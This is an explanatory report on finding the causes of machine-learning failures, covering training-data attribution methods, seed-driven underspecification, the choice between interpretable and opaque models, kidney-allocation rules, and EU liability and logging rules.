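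The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about influence functions than it appears, because the measurement used to check them was also unreliable. Training the original model a little longer on all the data changed the error on one test photograph by an amount that could exceed the effect of deleting one training image. The researchers suggested removing groups of images instead.

Many later tests do this. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 training runs of the language model GPT-2, each on half of the data, and checks whether a method can rank the runs by their error on a given text. It also compares removing the highest-scoring examples with removing random ones.

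*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Its estimates address the question that Bae and colleagues identified, not the effect of retraining from scratch. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to approximation errors and unfinished training, and also to the definition of influence functions, since a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

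The method that best predicts the results of retraining is MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly, rather than approximate, how a small change in each example's weighting would have altered the result. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of a small image classifier's training images, MAGIC's predictions of the retrained model's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual errors, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning the 2-billion-weight language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

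For every output it explains, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. That may be acceptable for one serious failure, and is far less than retraining without each document in turn. But the investigator needs the random seed and the order of the data, which the developer must have kept. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and some standard procedures don't. MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data are removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom did not test the method on the full training of a large language model.

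### Finding the documents behind a known fact

Some tests measure whether a method can find the documents that taught the model something, rather than whether it can predict errors. Sindlinger and colleagues removed certain kinds of sentences, retrained their models, and identified the knowledge the models had lost. For that knowledge, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the kind they had removed. For the largest model, the best result from three versions of the influence function ranged from 30% for one grammatical pattern to 86% for another. For facts, it was 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

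Many of the other high-scoring sentences were less directly relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, one version mostly returned sentences that mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have helped the model by teaching it to favour a common name, but an investigator looking for the source of a false claim could mistake them for noise. The study used one training run per condition, and its largest training set was about 1/240 the size of Steerling-8B's.

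In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained firmer ground truth by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from their documents. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, it found less than 10%. A stronger method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. A real error repeated across many websites would probably resemble the harder cases.

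Part of the problem was the usual training loss. A token's gradient under this loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Once the model has learned a fact well, p may be 0.99, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing and the rest of the document outweighs it. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and scored each document by its few strongest tokens. With 50 documents per fact and distractors present, the share of correct documents found by one simple gradient method rose from 1% to 100%.

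Changing the loss also improved results in retraining tests on a separate benchmark, by up to 4.9 times. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of deleting or reweighting examples. An investigator can use the scores to decide which documents to examine first, but still needs a retraining test before blaming a failure on those documents.

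### Why a similar passage may not be a cause

Steerling-8B's training data attribution converts the model's internal representation of an output into a search query and retrieves the closest training passages from an index built with a different model. It does not estimate how much those passages influenced the output, because the inverse curvature needed for that is infeasible to compute for a model of this size. Madsen and colleagues call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

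A search based on similarity can't distinguish a training passage that contributed to an error from one that contradicts it. Suppose a search for "take 50 mg" returns a leaflet that recommends 5 mg of the same drug. The leaflet closely matches the answer in subject and wording, but removing it from the training data would probably make the error more likely. The real cause might be a badly scanned table about other drugs, which looks nothing like the answer.

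Koh and Liang saw both problems in image classifiers. In a model that distinguished 7s from 1s, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7. When a network correctly recognised a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs that looked very different from the fish. Yu and colleagues found that comparing a model's final internal representations worked poorly in every setting, even for the easier task of finding documents that state a fact.

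Keyword search did well in the same experiments because the invented facts had distinctive names. Searching for the drug's name is therefore a sensible first step for an investigator, and so is using Steerling-8B's retrieval. Either can find a passage with the wrong dose, which someone can then remove to test its effect.

### The same data with different random seeds

Retraining a network on the same data with a different random seed produces a different model, because the seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that such models can have nearly identical test scores and still behave differently in use. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the standard test.

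| Models that differ only in their seeds | Standard test | Test of behaviour outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Accuracy on pixelated images 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations and real employment figures 0.3 to 0.7 |
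| 100 models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | The same correlation, 0.26 to 0.51 |

They also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed alike on the types of camera used in training but varied more on a new type. The standard test would not show whether a hospital that bought the new camera had a good model or a poor one.

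The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was a different kind of fault, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. It helped to predict who died in those records, so any accurate model would tend to learn it, whatever the seed. In an underspecified failure, the data allow both a good model and a bad one, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by retraining on the *same* data several times. If every copy fails, the data or the task is the likely source, but if only some do, the data alone can't explain why the model under investigation failed.

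### What it means to say that an example caused a failure

Suppose 60% of random seeds produce a model that recommends the wrong dose, whether or not the suspected documents are in the training data. An investigator who retrains once without those documents still has a 40% chance of getting a model that recommends the right dose, and so of wrongly blaming the documents.

Repeating the test helps estimate how much the documents change the failure rate. If 12 of 20 models fail when trained with the documents and 4 of 20 fail without them, the documents appear to raise the failure rate from 20% to 60%, though with so few runs the true difference could be about 12 to 68 percentage points. If the estimates are right, at least two-thirds of the models that failed after training with the documents would not have failed without them, given the same seeds. But the test can't show whether the deployed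 model is one of them.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and defines an example's influence as how removing it changes that distribution. In one small experiment, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. An attribution method that measures only average changes would have ranked this example as unimportant, even though removing it would have increased the chance of getting an unusually bad model.

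Ordinary influence scores vary with the random seed too. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when only the seed or the order of the data changed. So a list of "responsible" documents from a single training run may partly reflect chance.

MAGIC avoids this variation by fixing the seed and the data order. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish an example's effect on one specific model from its average effect on new models trained the same way. The effect on the specific model is closer to what a court needs when it decides who is responsible for a particular death. A developer deciding whether to keep the documents in the next training set needs the average effect. The two effects can differ, since a document might by chance cause one model to fail while making almost no difference on average.

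### What an interpretable model makes easier

With an additive model, an investigator can read the faulty rule directly, and retraining takes little compute. The pneumonia records cover about 14,000 patients, so a hospital that had recorded which patients went to intensive care could refit the model many times on an ordinary computer, with and without those patients. For logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, training has a single solution, so the random seed doesn't affect the result and influence functions closely match retraining.

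Training can also produce many interpretable models that perform equally well. One additive model might rely on asthma and another on inhaler prescriptions. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in simple models too, including one that predicts medical traits from genes. But a person can see where two additive models differ by comparing their curves, whereas telling apart two networks with the same test score requires experiments.

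Reading the model may not be enough to find the fault. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model went on to misclassify many children in the test data. The weight for being a child did not stand out, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights. Influence functions made the problem clear immediately, because the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential on one such error as any other patient.

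Yet those four records were correct. The fault arose because Koh and Liang had deleted 20 others, and influence scores can't identify records that are missing from the data. In a real hospital, an investigator would have to ask why the dataset contained so few children.

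## Choosing a model whose failures will have to be explained

An organisation has to choose its model before it knows how that model will fail. If an interpretable model is as accurate as the best opaque one, its only disadvantage is the work of building it. People disagree about what to do when the interpretable model is less accurate, or when nobody has tried to build one.

Rudin wants organisations to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) allows an exception where an opaque model is "absolutely necessary" but doubts that this ever happens. It adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and online advertising, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model. In effect, anyone who wants an opaque model would have to show that they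 looked for an equally accurate interpretable one and failed to find it. This position gives less guidance on how much accuracy to give up if the search fails.

Others put proven accuracy first, especially in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should choose the model that does best in trials and use it only for the task the trials covered. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that prioritising it may be a "lethal prejudice".

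The comparison with drugs is a good reason not to demand an explanation for everything, but it has limits. Aspirin stays the same, while a developer may retrain a model every few months, and the trial covered only the old version. Trials also tend to report average results. Suppose a new model corrects 3% of a hospital's decisions but has a hidden fault that makes another 2% wrong. The trial would show a net improvement of one percentage point, and the hospital would adopt the faulty model. In the pneumonia case, a trial could have exposed the asthma pattern only after the model had sent some patients with asthma home.

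A compromise is to use the opaque model, test its explanations and keep good records. Selbæk and Hammer's results support this for tabular data, at least for people who mainly want good predictions. For open-ended conversation there may be no alternative, because no interpretable model performs nearly as well. However, the explanations may miss whatever causes a failure.

### A break-even calculation

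Whether an interpretable model makes sense in a particular case depends largely on how much accuracy it loses and how much sooner it lets people find a fault.

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions a year, and its interpretable model is wrong one percentage point more often than the opaque one. That costs 1,000 extra errors a year. Suppose also that either model would develop one hidden fault a year, perhaps because clerks change how they record a diagnosis, and that the fault turns 2% of decisions into errors until someone finds and repairs it. The fault causes errors at a rate of 2,000 a year. If people find it six months sooner in the interpretable model, they prevent 1,000 errors, which exactly makes up for the lower accuracy. In general:

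months sooner needed = 12 × accuracy gap / (share of decisions affected × faults per year)

Because the gap and the share are both in percentage points, the number of decisions cancels out, and the answer is the same for a small clinic and a national health service.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Months sooner needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Accuracy gap of 0.34 points | 2 |
| Accuracy gap of 1.87 points | 11 |
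| Fault affects 0.5% of decisions | 24 |
| One fault every four years | 24 |
| An error from the fault does three times as much harm as an ordinary error | 2 |

The two alternative gaps are rough translations of the TabArena averages, treating the benchmark's measure of error as a plain error rate. If an EBM is wrong 10% of the time, LightGBM would be wrong about 9.7% of the time and the leading pretrained network about 8.1%. An organisation that expected to find faults nine months sooner in an EBM should choose the EBM over LightGBM, but the pretrained network over the EBM. It should also choose the opaque model if faults are rare or affect few decisions.

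Good monitoring of the opaque model can also change which model is the better choice. If the organisation compares predictions with outcomes every month and would catch the fault within four months, an interpretable model can shorten the fault by at most four months. Under the starting assumptions, that is too little to justify choosing it, however easy it is to read. Monitoring works less well when outcomes take years to appear or when the organisation never learns them. A bank, for example, does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. Faults can then last for years, and a readable model is worth more.

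The time saved is the least well supported number in the calculation, because the studies of planted faults did not measure it. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule before deployment, which would have prevented every error the fault could cause. But reading the weights of Koh and Liang's diabetes model did not reveal that the data contained too few children. If reading the model gives people a 50% chance of finding a fault a year sooner, and otherwise saves no time, the expected saving is six months, just enough to break even in the starting case.

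### Rules for most kidneys, review for the rest

An organisation can also use interpretable rules only for the decisions that those rules handle well, and send the rest elsewhere. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tests such a design on the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. Local organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can depart from the order to place a kidney faster, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

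The models predict *p*, the chance that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 places in the order. Pollack and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 for taking an easy-to-place one out of it. The average penalty is then 1 − *p* for keeping a kidney in the order and 0.5*p* for taking it out. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so a kidney should leave the order if its *p* is below 2/3.

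The interpretable part consists of a decision tree and 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for *p*, estimated from kidneys not used to create the rule. If the whole interval lies above or below 2/3, the rule settles the decision. If the interval includes 2/3, the evidence is too weak to choose. For example, the tree's rule for a group of otherwise promising kidneys with scarring of 10% or more had an interval from 0.486 to 0.710. No forest rule covered these kidneys, so the system deferred them.

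The system accepts a decision if the tree and the forest rules agree, or if only one of them is confident. It reached a decision on 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 1,393. Neither the tree nor the rules were confident in 1,043 of the deferred cases, and the two confidently predicted opposite actions in the other 350. Deferrals were most common for kidneys of intermediate quality, which often have both good and bad signs.

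In practice, a person could review the deferred kidneys, but the study used XGBoost, an opaque model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, in place of that person. The study therefore does not show how well or how quickly people would handle these cases. When XGBoost decided only the deferred kidneys, the average cost across all cases was 9.1% higher than if it had decided every case.

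| How the rules treated the kidney | Kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agreed | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree was sure | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest rules were sure | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | – | 70.4% |

Where the tree and the forest rules agreed, the interpretable rules lost almost no accuracy. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 3,060 kidneys that only one of them classified confidently. If the system defers those too, the rules settle 79.4% of kidneys and the extra cost falls to 3.1%. Settling them by rule is as bad as leaving about 167 more hard-to-place kidneys in the normal order. These kidneys were also harder for XGBoost to classify than the deferred ones, so the system did not always defer the hardest cases.

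The test set contained 2,738 discarded kidneys whose quality score was good enough that patients did not have to give special consent to be offered them. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of these for faster placement, and the mixed system would have flagged 1,920, or 159 fewer. Nobody knows how many of the flagged kidneys would have been transplanted.

In return, people could check 113 rules instead of 21,574 separate decisions. As a trial, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight takes kidneys out of the normal order when the donor's creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, is very high, even if the kidney's overall score is good. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well after transplant. Like the asthma rule, this rule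 may describe past practice accurately and still be a poor guide to what doctors should do. But the agent chose its own literature and criteria, so doctors would need to repeat the check.

A reader can also spot a problem in the tree that the accuracy figures do not reveal. One of its rules applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never apply to a new one. The share of kidneys that patients accepted early fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. The study mixed both periods in its training and test data, so its results do not show how the rules or XGBoost would perform on kidneys from later years.

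### What the EU's AI Act requires

The choice of model also affects who has to explain a failure, and who pays if nobody can. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including automatic logging, after delays to technical standards and national supervision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

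Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that deploys an opaque model today may therefore never have to keep logs under the Act, and anyone investigating a failure may have to work without them.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity. This duty formally began on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system start only in December 2027, so it probably has little effect before then. A provider can describe the harm within days, but finding its cause inside an opaque model may take weeks or months. The provider pays for that work, and everyone else who uses the model is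 at risk until it is finished.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must explain a decision to the person it affects. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, says that people can ask for a clear account of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for most of the uses listed in the Act. The provider has to supply instructions that help the deployer answer, but does not have to deal with the person directly. A bank that buys an opaque credit model may therefore have to give customers explanations that it cannot produce alone. The account need not trace the model's whole computation, so a bank might meet the duty and still give an investigator little useful information.

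The amendments also strengthened the Commission's AI Office. It can order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and retain data. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The office can fine a company that refuses, but the company cannot provide a faithful explanation if nobody has one.

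### Who has to prove what in court

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. Older products stay under the previous directive. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

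1. If the person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
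3. If the manufacturer does disclose it, but technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link, or both. The person must first show that what they want the court to presume is likely.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules shift part of the burden of opacity to the manufacturer. Suppose the family of the pneumonia patient sues over the network that scored him as low risk. One death does not prove a defect, because some low-risk patients die even when a model works well. The family's experts might be able to show that changing asthma to "no" raises the predicted risk for many patients, but not be able to follow the computation. If that persuades the court that a defect is likely, the manufacturer has to rebut it, even though its own engineers cannot follow the computation either.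 The family still has to pay for the tests and could lose if the results are weak.

Opacity matters less with the chatbot, because a court can see that recommending 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg is unsafe, even if the court doesn't know which part of the network produced the error.

Manufacturers also have a defence that could leave the victim to bear the loss: they avoid liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The maker of an opaque model might argue this about a fault hidden in its weights. The argument would be weaker if fitting an additive model to the same data, or simply changing one input, would have revealed the pattern behind the fault. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and can exclude it for specific kinds of product. A product is not defective merely because a better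 one exists, so a claimant could not win just by pointing to a more interpretable model.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a refused loan, so someone harmed that way has to rely on other laws. A hospital that only uses a model it bought is not normally liable under the directive, but one that develops its own model, or substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service, may count as the manufacturer.

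### What to record if the model is opaque

An organisation that chooses an opaque model should decide what to record before the model makes its first decision. It needs:

- *Each decision*: the exact input the model received, its output, the time, and any random seed and settings. For a language model, the input is the assembled prompt.
- *The model*: a preserved copy of every version, with a hash that links each output to the version that produced it. If another company runs the model, the contract should require that company to keep the copies and give notice of changes.
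- *People's actions*: who saw the output, what they decided, whether they overrode the model and what happened afterward.
- *Training*: the data, code, random seeds and order of examples, for retraining tests. A buyer may need a contractual right to have the provider run them.
- *Tests of explanations*: the method and settings, chosen in advance, with the results on planted faults and nonsense controls.
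- *The reason for the choice*: the best interpretable model the team could build, how much less accurate it was, and the assumptions behind accepting an opaque one. The team can keep running the interpretable model alongside the opaque one and review cases where they disagree.

Someone outside the team that runs the system should hold a copy of its records that neither the team nor the system can alter. Under the Product Liability Directive, injured people generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. Records kept for only a few months are therefore of little use, although data protection law may limit how long an organisation can keep personal data.

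The organisation should also test its records. Every few months, someone who did not build the system can pick an old decision, load the saved version of the model and try to reproduce the output from the records alone. If they cannot, the organisation still has time to fix its logging before a failure.
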